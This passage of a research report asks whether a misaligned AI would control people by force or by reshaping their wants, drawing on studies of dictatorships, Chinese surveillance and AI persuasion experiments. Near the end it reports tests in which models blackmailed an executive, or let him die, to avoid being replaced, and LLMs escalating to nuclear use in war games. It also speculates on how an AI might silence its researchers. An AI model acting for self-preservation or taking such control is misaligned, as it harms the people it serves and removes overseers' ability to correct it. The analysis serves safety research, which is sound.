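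The counts could be wrong in either direction. Human rights groups now report abuses more thoroughly, so the data probably miss more of the early killings, and the true fall may be larger. But Guriev and Treisman found that recent rulers tend to hide their violence, while earlier ones often advertised it. Franco, for example, had a death sentence called *garrote y prensa*, strangulation with press coverage. Successful concealment would make recent rulers look milder than they are. Guriev and Treisman thought better reporting biased the data more than concealment did, and they trusted the data only to distinguish rulers whose records differ enormously.

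A state can also kill less without coercing less. Guriev and Treisman noted that old-style dictators used horrifying punishments partly because they caught so few of their opponents. Suppose the police catch one dissident in a hundred. To give every dissident an expected penalty of 10, they must impose a penalty of 1,000 on each one they catch. If better surveillance lets them catch one in two, a penalty of 20 deters just as much. The state is then far less cruel, but people still obey to avoid punishment.

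Some of the decline reflects a shift to milder coercion. Fidel Castro jailed some dissidents for more than ten years, while his brother Raúl held them for a few days, long enough to intimidate them without attracting attention. Other rulers use house arrest, or take away dissidents' jobs and travel documents.

### Rulers who want to seem competent

Guriev and Treisman argue that some dictators, whom they call informational autocrats, survive by seeming competent. To test this theory, they compared speeches to the general public by seven old-style dictators, five informational autocrats and six democratic leaders. The old-style dictators used more words about violence than the informational autocrats (1.41 per cent of their speeches against 0.51 per cent) and fewer about economic performance (about 1 per cent against 2.3 per cent). On both measures, the informational autocrats were much like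 the democrats. Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore talked about the economy almost as much as International Monetary Fund officials do in their briefings.

They also used Gallup surveys from 2006 to 2017 to check whether ordinary citizens believe the message. In the countries with the least press freedom, people with university degrees were nearly 8 percentage points less likely than others to say that the media were free. Where the press was free, there was no gap. Graduates in authoritarian states also approved less of their leaders, although they were more satisfied with their own lives. This fits the theory that educated people see through the propaganda. But education might instead make people want more say in politics, in which case graduates might object to an autocrat however competent they thought he was.

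Some of these rulers seem to have been popular. Guriev and Treisman wrote that at least some dictators survive not by preventing people from rebelling but by "removing their desire to do so". This resembles contented compliance, except that the ruler, as in their model, has changed what people believe about him rather than what they want.

Evidence of violence can destroy such a ruler's reputation. In Ukraine in 2000, a tape that appeared to implicate President Leonid Kuchma in the killing of a journalist set off protests that eventually led to the Orange Revolution. In Poland in the 1980s, the security services' murder of a popular priest had a similar effect.

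### Rulers who tried to remake values

Some regimes did try to change what people wanted. Hitler, Stalin and Mao all imposed ideologies that demanded devotion to the state, but they also used terror on an enormous scale. So even these obvious cases are not evidence that shaping what people want replaces force.

One possible reason is that the shaping was failing and terror had to make up for it. Another, suggested by Guriev and Treisman, is that official ideologies nearly always described the regime's opponents as evil, which helped to motivate the state's agents to hurt them. Hume pointed out that a ruler must lead his soldiers by their opinions. Ideology lets the ruler do this by shaping the guards so that they will coerce everyone else, and more shaping then leads to more force. Mussolini went further and hoped that violence itself would reform Italians, whom he called a "race of sheep".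 His government held tens of thousands of resisters in camps on remote islands.

Fewer rulers now try to remake their citizens' values. Guriev and Treisman recorded which non-democracies had an official ideology, meaning a doctrine that top officials endorsed and that influenced the country's laws. The share fell from 42 per cent in 1983 to around 20 per cent in the 1990s and 2000s. The share with Marxist regimes fell from 28 per cent to about 7 per cent over the same period, which accounts for nearly all of the decline. The figures therefore mostly reflect the collapse of communism, and don't show that dozens of rulers separately tried to change their citizens' values and found that it took too many resources.

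Governments can also indoctrinate people without an official ideology. *Varieties of indoctrination* (Neundorf, Nazrullaeva and colleagues, 2024) presents a dataset that measures indoctrination across 160 countries from 1945 onwards. The dataset draws on the judgements of 760 country experts and has 27 indicators (Neundorf, 2023, *Varieties of Indoctrination (V-Indoc) Dataset Available for Download*). These cover, for example, how far politics enters the curriculum, how tightly the state controls teachers, and how much patriotism there is in lessons and the media. A government with no doctrine in its laws could still score highly if it dismissed teachers for their politics and used history lessons to glorify the nation.

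The experts rated what governments did in schools and newsrooms, not what pupils wanted when they left school. A country could score high whether its pupils became devoted patriots or recited their lessons and then forgot them. Neundorf and colleagues offered the data as a starting point for studying the consequences of indoctrination, and the scores alone can't show whether it works (premise 3) or lasts (premise 4).

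Today's autocrats still care how people want to live. Talgatova's review of recent research, *Information Control in Autocracies* (2026), gives examples from China and Russia. In 2021, Chinese agencies issued rules against "feminine-looking men" in entertainment. Chinese authorities have also cracked down on pessimism, such as the opinion that hard work is useless. In Russia, campaigns urging people to have more children are becoming more prominent, and in 2023 the head of the Orthodox Church endorsed a bill that would class the childfree lifestyle as an extremist ideology. These governments apparently want citizens who are keener on work and family. But a ban on praising childlessness controls what people say, and may produce only preference falsification. Talgatova concludes that researchers still don't know how information control affects public opinion or the stability of regimes in the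 long term.

The historical trend is therefore evidence that many rulers came to find persuasion more useful than terror, but not that shaping preferences works better than force. This is because the rulers who reduced their violence mostly didn't try to change people's values, and the best-known rulers who did try were among the most violent.

### What happened when surveillance became cheaper

The break-even calculation earlier in this report implied that cheap surveillance makes coercion more attractive. China's police began building a national digital surveillance system, the Golden Shield Project, around the turn of the century, and some places finished it earlier than others. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, used these differences in timing to study what local governments did with the system.

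In Xu's theory, a ruler faces a few radicals and many moderates. A protest succeeds only if both take part, but everyone hides their views, so the ruler can't tell who the radicals are. He spends money on welfare and public services for everybody, which doesn't satisfy the radicals but keeps the moderates from protesting. If surveillance then reveals the radicals, he can arrest them for less money and spend less on everyone else.

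The first phase of the project gave police linked databases of residents, identity scanners in hotels and stations, and software that searched the internet for signs of unrest. If someone on a watch list bought a ticket to Beijing to present a petition, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop him. About 40 prefectures (groups of counties) had finished this phase by 2005, and some 280 finished later.

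Xu compared how spending on police, prosecutors and courts changed in the two groups. After the system was complete, county governments in the early prefectures spent 11.6 per cent more on security than would be expected from the comparison group. This estimate assumes that spending in the two groups would otherwise have changed in parallel. A second method, which adjusts for each county's spending the year before, gave 3.6 per cent. Xu treated the two figures as upper and lower bounds, and a third method gave 6.9 per cent.

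The second phase added street cameras, which about 660 counties tried out first. Police in those counties detained about 0.1 more political activists per county each year than police elsewhere, almost doubling detentions from an average of 0.13. The effect remained when Xu left out Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, where repression is heaviest. The records contain only 4,531 detentions over twelve years and surely miss many, but this would distort the comparison only if the cameras changed the share of detentions that became known.

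In counties that had completed the first-phase system, yearly security spending rose by about 29 million yuan more than elsewhere, while welfare spending rose by about 31 million less. Spending on agriculture also grew more slowly. Xu argued that a shortage of money can't explain this, because the savings were larger than the extra security spending. Local governments seem to have decided that they no longer needed to keep so many people satisfied.

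This report counts welfare as payment, so Xu's study shows coercion replacing payment. The study didn't measure propaganda, so it doesn't show whether cheaper surveillance also led the state to persuade people more, as Gitmez and Sonin's model predicts.

Hugo Chávez, whom Guriev and Treisman list as an informational autocrat, used information in a similar way. In 2004, his government in Venezuela identified several million voters who had tried to remove him from office, and passed their names around the bureaucracy. Research that Xu cites found that these voters' earnings then fell by 5 per cent, a loss that counts of killings or prisoners would not include.

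### Facial recognition and the weather

More arrests don't prove that surveillance prevents unrest. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested for this effect by combining records of 9,267 protests, demands and political threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with government contracts for facial-recognition AI.

They first found that unrest leads to purchases. When a prefecture had one standard deviation more unrest than usual, its police bought about 0.2 standard deviations more facial-recognition AI in the following quarter. This makes it hard to tell whether the purchases affect unrest, since the places that buy the technology are the ones that expect trouble.

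Beraja and colleagues used the weather to get round this difficulty. Rain, thunder and wind affect whether people gather in the street, and the police can't control them. The researchers identified which weather tended to come with unrest, then compared its effect in places where the police owned more or less AI. A one-standard-deviation increase in the police's stock of AI reduced the effect of such weather on unrest by about a quarter. Where police had also bought high-resolution cameras, the effect fell by about half. Cameras alone made no clear difference, and neither did AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools.

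The result for AI without cameras is somewhat weak statistically, since it passes the usual test in only two of four versions. The researchers also didn't claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI. But their study and Xu's together are decent evidence that cheap surveillance makes coercion both more effective and more tempting. Neither study measured whether people became more content. People who don't protest because facial recognition would identify them are still as unhappy as before.

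Fear of surveillance may also wear off. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, argued that monitoring in China makes people follow everyday rules because they watch themselves and one another, but that the effect weakens as they get used to it and revise their estimate of the risk. Coercion would then also be prone to something like relapse, and the ruler would have to punish people occasionally to keep the threat believable. Secrecy makes this harder, because hidden surveillance can't frighten people who don't know about it, even though it helps the police find opponents. Guo and Kostka, in *Knowing Is Disturbing*, describe digital surveillance and censorship as largely hidden from the public and made to seem normal by propaganda.

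### Returning to open repression

Some rulers who adopted persuasion have not kept to it, which suggests that it is not simply the better method. Guriev and Treisman thought that Turkey might have gone back to open dictatorship after the attempted coup of 2016, when the government detained tens of thousands of people. Deng, Demes and Chen wrote in *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State* that the Chinese state increasingly suppressed civil rights and extended mass surveillance between late 2012 and 2020, compared with its record under the previous two leaders. Both changes came after, or near the end of, the period covered by Guriev and Treisman's data on killings, so the downward trend in killings may not have continued.

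These rulers kept using persuasion when they turned to force. Talgatova argued that researchers should stop treating censorship, propaganda, surveillance and repression as separate choices, because governments combine them. Surveillance helps a government decide whom to arrest and which stories to promote. Governments in China, Russia and Belarus have staged public confessions, in which dissidents recite scripts about their own disloyalty. The government silences dissidents by arresting them, then uses the recordings as propaganda. Russia under Putin was one of Guriev and Treisman's main examples of a government that hides its repression, so its use of public confessions suggests that it now sometimes finds visible force more useful.

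Open violence may also backfire less often than people think. Guriev and Treisman cite a study of 46 cases between 1989 and 2011 in which a government responded to an unarmed protest by killing more than 25 people. The killings provoked further mobilisation in 30 per cent of cases and defections from the security forces in 17 per cent. A ruler who otherwise expected to lose power might accept those risks. The figures probably understate the risks, though, since rulers are more likely to order a massacre when they trust their troops to carry it out.

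Rulers who rely on persuasion can also lose power. Taiwan's dictatorship moved from open repression to managing information, and then to democracy in the 1990s. Guriev and Treisman thought this would happen wherever growth continued, because a ruler who wants to look competent has to deliver prosperity, which increases the number of educated people he must either bribe or censor.

### How far the record applies to an AI

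Poor information is one of the main reasons human rulers have had to keep ordinary people satisfied. An AI that read people's messages and talked to them every day might know exactly who would organise resistance. If it behaved like the county governments Xu studied, it would remove those few people and spend less on keeping everyone else content. It could also use this knowledge to work out what each person would accept in return for cooperating. Xu couldn't rule out that Chinese governments had begun to direct benefits at individuals in this way.

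With today's technology, an AI would still need human guards. Facial recognition can detect a gathering, but somebody has to break it up. The Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026) describes Han Zhang's research on this problem. Dictators rely on local police and neighbourhood workers to act on what the cameras show, and have historically had little way to check whether those agents patrol. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police departments hired fewer officers in the year after they bought AI, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks. The number of people who must cooperate therefore seems to be falling.

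A human ruler also has to think about how his rule will end. Among dictators who left office between 1946 and 2013, 36 per cent of those with no recorded political killings were in exile, in prison or dead within a year. For those with more than 10,000 killings a year, the figure was 86 per cent. Brutality may not have caused the difference, and it may help other rulers stay in power. But a dictator who hopes to retire has a personal reason for restraint that an AI might lack.

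Mortality also limits how far a ruler can shape people's preferences. A man who seizes power at fifty and rewrites the school curriculum will be old before the first pupils taught under it hold positions of power, and his successor may drop the project. An AI whose goals survived its own upgrades could wait for several generations to grow up. Human rulers' failure to benefit from shaping preferences is therefore weaker evidence that an AI would fail than that another human ruler would.

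The researchers who study a misaligned AI, and any competing AI systems, would be the nearest equivalents of a dictator's informed elite. The AI could try to silence them or win them over, but they would make persuasion difficult for it, as educated people do for an autocrat.

The economic reason for restraint applies most directly to an AI. Guriev and Treisman argued that terror now does more economic damage than it used to because modern economies depend on skilled people, who work badly or emigrate when the state frightens them. An AI that needed engineers to run its power stations would have the same reason to keep them willing. But this would protect only the people whose skills the AI needed. It could treat its engineers well and rule everyone else by fear, much as Huxley thought the Soviet Union was doing in 1958.

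## Experiments on people: resistance to control and the durability of persuasion

Experiments can isolate the effect of fear on how well people work, though only with mild penalties. This is hard to do from historical records because governments that frighten people also do many other things. Other experiments measure how much an AI can persuade people in conversation and how much of the effect remains months later.

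### Holding back under control

Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, had strangers play a game in pairs. One player, the agent, started with 120 points and chose how many to give up. The other, the principal, started with none and received two points for each one the agent gave up. Before the agent chose, the principal could either set no limit or impose a minimum of 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the version of the game. There was no fee for imposing the minimum, so a principal who expected the agent to be selfish had good reason to do it.

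Each agent stated what he would give in either case, so the comparison is between the same people. These are the average amounts they gave up:

| Minimum the principal could impose | When left free | When controlled |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 25.1 | 12.2 |
| 10 points | 23.0 | 17.5 |
| 20 points | 17.4 | 25.4 |

When principals could impose a minimum of 5, those who did received about 24 points on average, and those who left the agent free received about 50. The minimum forced the stingiest agents to give a little, but most agents gave less in response. Most of those who gave less said they took it as a sign of distrust. A minimum of 20 also provoked resentment, but it extracted enough from the selfish agents to leave the principal better off than with no minimum.

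Attempts to repeat this have had mixed results. In 2012, Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner reported four repetitions of the two weaker versions, with 476 participants in all. Agents still held something back when controlled, but usually too little to undermine the benefit of control.

The finding matters for an AI that needs more from people than it can check. If it could verify only that its engineers had turned up at the power station, resentful ones might do nothing more. If it could inspect every repair, it would lose much less by controlling them. The game only partly tests premise 2, the claim that opposing wants cause recurring losses and risk, because an agent could do nothing worse than give the minimum. He couldn't sabotage the principal or join with other agents against him.

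### The price of being late

In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) tested a real penalty on people who didn't know they were in a study. Parents at ten private day-care centres in Haifa were supposed to collect their children by four in the afternoon. When they were late, a teacher had to wait. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late arrivals. Then six of the centres, chosen at random, began fining parents 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more. A babysitter at the time earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. Twelve weeks later, the centres cancelled the fine without giving a reason.

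Before the fine, the six centres averaged 8 late arrivals a week each. They averaged about 16 while the fine was in force and about 19 in the four weeks after it ended. The four centres that never had a fine went from 10 a week to about 8 over the same period.

One explanation is that the fine gave parents information. Before the fine, they didn't know what would happen if they were late too often, and they may have feared that the centre would exclude their child. The fine gave them reason to think it was the worst they would face. If so, the centres had accidentally weakened a threat, and a bigger one would have worked. Gneezy and Rustichini conceded that a very large fine might well have stopped lateness.

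The better-known explanation is that the fine turned a favour into a service. Parents who had hurried because they didn't want to impose on the teacher could now pay for the extra time with a clear conscience. If this is right, governing by penalties is risky, because the fine would have destroyed a want that had made parents comply without a penalty, and cancelling the fine didn't restore it within four weeks. It would also be a counterexample to premise 1, that coercion leaves people's wants as they were, though the change worked against whoever imposed the fine.

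It is unclear how general the result is. For *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues described the day-care situation to online participants and asked how they would behave. The fine reduced the lateness participants expected, and the researchers found no sign of the change in moral attitudes that the second explanation requires. People may be bad at predicting their own lateness, so this is weaker evidence than a count of parents who actually arrive late. But lateness also fell when a French city fined late parents, the opposite of the Haifa result. The city had involved parents in planning the scheme and explained how delays strained staff. It also scaled the fine to the delay and the parents' income, and kept exclusion as a last resort.

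Psychologists' research on punishment, which Gneezy and Rustichini reviewed, supports premises 1 and 2 more generally. A penalty usually reduces the behaviour it follows, but the behaviour tends to return when the penalty stops. People also adapt, so a penalty that never gets harsher tends to lose some of its effect. Huxley made a similar point in 1958. Coercion may therefore take more resources each year, even if nobody rebels. None of this research shows that heavy and reliable penalties fail while they are in force.

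### How far an AI can move a stranger

The largest test of AI against skilled human persuaders is reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly at the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute. The team ran four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. Participants weren't told whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

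To give the humans a fair chance, the researchers recruited debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions, and let them choose the policies. They also offered prizes of up to £1,000 to everyone except the randomly chosen workers.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift they caused, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
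| 132 randomly chosen online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, with the AI as a practice partner | 9.7 | 4.1 |

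The coaching let debaters see what the AI would have said at any point in their own past conversations. It narrowed the gap a little, though the debaters' improvement was too small to rule out chance. Across the first two experiments, no individual human's estimated effect exceeded the AI's average. Among participants who began by opposing a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group.

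The AI seems to have won mostly by writing more. It replied in under a second with 294 words on average, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Under those limits, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and the number of claims predicted persuasion well across humans and AI. Participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up, and false claims moved them about as much as true ones.

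In the fourth experiment, 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children competed with an AI to raise more for the same charity. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with people who had chatted about something else, those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6p more on average, and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3p more. So the AI's advantage extended beyond people's stated beliefs to how much they donated.

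The canvassers earned £140 an hour, so a ten-minute conversation cost about £23. That rate was deliberately generous, but any human persuader has to be paid for every conversation, while an AI can hold thousands at once. The listener's attention is still scarce. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledged that 14 minutes of sustained conversation is hard to get from people outside a paid survey. An AI that people already consulted every day would find this much easier.

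These results give some indirect support to premise 3, that an AI can change people's wants without giving up too much to do it. Shifting opinions by text now takes few resources, and practice doesn't appear to let humans catch up with AI. However, the participants were volunteers talking to strangers, and a friend or a doctor might be more persuasive than any of the humans in the table. A larger problem is that the experiments measured changes in people's opinions, which aren't the same as changes in what they want.

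### What is left after months

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, after a median of ten months, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments re-rated the policies. The AI had originally shifted these people's ratings by 12.9 points, of which 1.9 remained. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Participants in the charity experiment got a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversation, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much they gave.

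Studies with shorter follow-ups found that more of the persuasion lasted. Hackenburg and colleagues' earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), used similar conversations about British politics and checked again after a month. Another team tested chatbots during the 2024 American presidential election. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Trump moved Harris voters almost 4 points towards him on a 100-point scale, while a chatbot that favoured Harris moved Trump voters about 2.3 points towards her. Vargiu and Nai's commentary on the experiment, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, reported that roughly a third of the effect remained a month later.

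| What the AI changed | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|
| Views on British policies (2025 study) | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Support for a presidential candidate | 1 month | About a third |
| Views on British policies (2026 study) | 5–10 months | 14% |
| Donations to charity | About 4½ months | None detectable |

Most of the shift apparently disappears within weeks, and a small part stays for a long time. The effect doesn't seem to fade at a steady rate, because if 40 per cent survived each month, practically nothing would be left of the 12.9 points after ten months. This pattern is only suggestive, since it comes from comparing different studies with different AI models, and the 1.9 points could be anything from 0.4 to 3.3.

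Suppose it holds, and each conversation moves someone 13 points, of which 2 last. If the lasting parts add up, six or seven conversations would produce a durable shift as large as the original temporary one. If they don't, the AI has to keep repeating the conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues listed whether the effects add up among the questions for future research, and the answer matters a great deal for premise 4, the claim that changed wants last. Earlier, relapse counted as a serious drawback because each relapse required the whole treatment again. When the treatment is a 14-minute chat, even monthly repetition might take an AI very little effort. Shaping that wore off quickly could then still take less effort than coercion, as long as people kept talking to the AI.

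That dependence is a weakness, and a four-week experiment suggests what it might look like. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), participants judged whether items were true or false, first alone, then with a persuasive chatbot, then alone again. The chatbot improved their accuracy every week, and by slightly more at the end than at the beginning, but their unaided accuracy on new items fell over the four weeks. The researchers suspected short-term dependency or fatigue. An AI in this position keeps its influence only while people are using it, so those who switched it off, or switched to a rival, would largely escape that influence.

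Open persuasion seems to provoke less resistance than open control. Nature Asia (2025) noted that participants in the election experiment knew the AI would try to persuade them, yet their preferences still shifted. Agents in Kosfeld and Falk's game gave less when someone imposed even a trivial minimum. But learning that a chatbot has been trying for two years to change what one wants would be more alarming than learning that it is arguing for a candidate, and nobody has tested how people react to discovering such a long-term effort.

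### Closer to values, though only for a fortnight

A few studies from 2026 tried to change something deeper than a view on a policy, and their effects faded less.

*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) used two chatbots. One favoured deontology, the view that some acts are wrong even when they would do more good than harm, and the other favoured utilitarianism, which judges acts by their overall consequences. Each moved people towards its own outlook. Two weeks later, the utilitarian shift hadn't measurably weakened, while the deontological shift had weakened but not disappeared.

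*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) also found that changes lasted about two weeks, though in only 47 people. The researchers wrote that longer studies would be needed to show whether such effects last for months or years.

*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) followed 400 people and found that a reflective conversation with an AI moderately raised their scores for intellectual humility, the readiness to admit that one might be wrong. The gain was the same after 14 days as on the first day.

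Changed values may last better than changed opinions, but these studies followed up after two weeks and the opinion studies after a month or more, so the comparison isn't fair. People may also remember their earlier answers and try to be consistent, and it is easy to say on a questionnaire that one is open to correction. The studies do show that a short conversation can change how people describe their own character or morals, which makes it harder to dismiss premise 3 on the ground that AI can only supply facts.

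### Why an opinion is not a want

Suppose a woman rates a plan to build houses on farmland at 40 out of 100. An AI tells her, citing many figures, that the plan would lower rents, and she now rates it at 53. She wanted lower rents before the conversation and still does, but the AI has given her a new belief about how to get them. If rents keep rising after the houses are built, she will probably turn against the plan, and perhaps against the AI.

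Persuasion of this kind depends on wants people already have. This limits its use to a misaligned AI, which would have to connect each of its own goals to something people already cared about. The AI could claim connections that didn't exist, since participants were bad at spotting false claims, but then it would be like Guriev and Treisman's incompetent dictator, whom one true message could bring down.

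Changing someone's opinion also doesn't reliably change their behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues cited earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes and on actions could be unrelated, and in which the information-rich conversations that shifted opinions best did less to get people to act politically. The donation experiment measured an action, but people could give away part of an unexpected £1 without any change in what they wanted.

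The argument for preference-shaping depends on people continuing to want something for years, unprompted and at some disadvantage to themselves. In the strongest case, they would have rejected that want beforehand. None of the studies above comes close to this. Even studies of repeated conversations are recent. *Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset of people who discussed one topic with the same AI model over four weeks, was created partly because earlier work had often measured immediate shifts after a single exposure.

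No experiment has isolated participants from opposing views either, and it isn't clear which way this biases the results. After their 14 minutes, participants went back to their friends, newspapers and other chatbots, any of which might have changed their minds back. An AI that controlled most of what people heard could therefore have more lasting effects. But nobody argued for the other side during the conversation. If several AIs were competing, someone usually would, and even the immediate effect might be smaller.

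### A trial that would test the argument

A better experiment would compare the methods directly and then take them all away. Suppose researchers recruited 4,000 adults who had never volunteered and wanted them to work a weekly evening shift at a food bank. They could divide them at random into four groups:

- One group hands over a deposit and loses £10 of it for every missed shift, which is coercion in a mild form.
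- Another gets £10 for every shift.
- A third talks regularly to an AI that tries to make them want to be there.
- The last group gets only an invitation.

After two years the researchers would return what was left of the deposits, stop the wages and withdraw the AI. For another two years they would record who still came. They could also test how much money it took to get people to skip a shift, which would distinguish a strong want from a weak habit. Throughout the period, a rival AI could encourage half of each group to spend their evenings on something else.

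This experiment would measure the resources needed to shape people's wants, to maintain that shaping, and to coerce people each year. The break-even calculation used invented numbers for all three. If attendance collapsed in the deposit group and held up in the AI group, premises 1 and 4 would look much stronger. If both groups kept coming, coercion would have changed people's wants as well, and shaping would lose its special advantage. If both stopped, the AI's influence would have needed permanent upkeep. The wages group would show whether paying people, the simplest method, was enough.

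Even this trial would leave out the most important case, in which a misaligned AI instils wants that people would have refused. Volunteers would have to agree in advance to let an AI try to change what they want, and most would agree only to wants they could accept, such as helping at a food bank. A better design couldn't solve this, because it would be unethical to instil the other wants without permission, and anyone who gave permission would no longer be an example of someone who objects.

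Consent would become harder to interpret as the trial went on. Participants must be free to leave, but those who disliked the AI's influence would leave first, which would make the method look more successful than it was. Those it had changed most would be glad to continue because the treatment had made them so. An independent monitor would therefore have to judge their interests partly by what they had said at the start. The more durable the change, the less confidently the researchers could promise to undo it afterwards.

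Researchers could not ethically test some conditions. To keep people from hearing competing views for years, they would have to isolate them almost as completely as a prison does. Huxley's Controllers began with infants, who may well be easier to shape than adults, but no ethics committee would let an AI compete with a child's parents to decide what the child will want.

The records of a successful trial would be dangerous too. Hackenburg and colleagues withheld most of their transcripts, partly because conversations labelled with how much they had changed someone's opinion could help to train more persuasive models. The trial would produce four years of conversations labelled with how much they had changed what people want, which would be much more useful for training such models.

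## Tests of AI agents that meet resistance

The chatbots in those experiments tried to change people's minds because researchers had told them to, so the experiments don't show which method an AI would choose for itself when somebody stood in its way. Researchers have studied that choice with AI agents, which are language models that can take actions such as sending emails. In most of these tests, the researchers either left the agent few alternatives to force or told it which method to use. The results are therefore better evidence of what agents are able and willing to do than of what they would choose.

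### Blackmail at an invented company

In June 2025, Lynch and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published a study of agentic misalignment, in which an agent acts against the people it works for. They placed models in an invented company. According to Live Science's *Threaten an AI chatbot and it will lie, cheat*, they gave Anthropic's model Claude control of an email account and told it to "promote American industrial competitiveness". The model read emails showing that the company was about to replace it and that the person behind the decision was having an affair.

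Nobody told the models to threaten him, but many said they would expose the affair if he went ahead. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, reported the results for five of the 16 models in the study:

| Model | Developer | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% |
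| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% |

In one version, which the researchers called "extremely contrived", a company executive would die unless an emergency alert went out, and the model could cancel the alert. Most models would let him die if they faced replacement and his aims conflicted with theirs.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) includes an example of the reasoning written by models that resorted to blackmail. The model wrote that it could no longer serve American interests once the company removed it, and that using the affair would be the "most effective approach".

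The model had few other approaches to consider. In another sample, a model that decided against blackmail considered legitimate persuasion, but noted that a colleague had apparently tried that and failed. Its only tool was email, and the chief executive had approved the decision. Lynch and colleagues acknowledged that they had forced the models to choose between failure and harm, and that real work usually offers subtler alternatives. FOX 29's *AI willing to let humans die, blackmail to avoid shutdown, report finds* quoted the researchers as saying that the models turned to harmful acts "when we closed off ethical options".

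In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compared such research with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language, in which researchers relied too much on anecdotes and were too quick to see human traits in animals. They objected that the blackmail scenario ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put strong pressure on the model, so nobody knows whether it would behave the same way in a less contrived setting. They likened the model to an actor whose convincing performance as a gangster doesn't predict how he will behave offstage.

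The objection is fair about how often models would make threats, but it doesn't refute the narrower finding that models from five companies would make a serious threat when little else was likely to work. The bigger problem for the comparison with preference-shaping is that the model couldn't spend a year making itself so useful and agreeable that the man no longer wanted to replace it.

### Why later models stopped blackmailing

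Anthropic's later models do far better on the same test. Kutasov and colleagues, who work for the company, report a blackmail rate near zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic says every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score, according to heise online's *Anthropic finds answer*.

Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were trained on scenarios built much like the test, so their scores are less informative. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those scenarios. Opus 4.5 had no such training, so its score is more informative, although Anthropic had published the test scenario by then and accounts of it may have been in the training data.

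In three related tests, an experimental version of Claude Sonnet 4 did something harmful 22 per cent of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant refusing similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15 per cent. Examples in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasons lowered it to about 3 per cent. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant advised a user facing a dilemma, lowered it just as much.

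Kutasov and colleagues think the blackmail came from a gap in training. Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat. They think that when the model was left to handle a company's email on its own, it treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in stories do. In support of this, they found that harmful behaviour was more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. In one experiment, training on documents about Claude's principles and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

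If that explanation is right, the models chose blackmail because fictional AIs do, not because they had compared it with slower methods. In a story, blackmail is more dramatic than an AI being pleasant to someone for ten years. Lynch and colleagues instead wrote that the models had "calculated it as the optimal path". The models' written reasoning does look like calculation, but it may not show how they decided, as Williams and colleagues cautioned about their own chatbots.

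### Nuclear threats between language models

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, gave agents more options and more time. Three models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in a crisis. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation simulated an accident by replacing an action with a more extreme one, and the opponent couldn't tell that the change was accidental.

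The table shows the share of each model's games in which it reached each level. Tactical nuclear weapons are meant for the battlefield, while strategic strikes would hit the enemy's homeland.

| Model | Nuclear signalling, such as alerts | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
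| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

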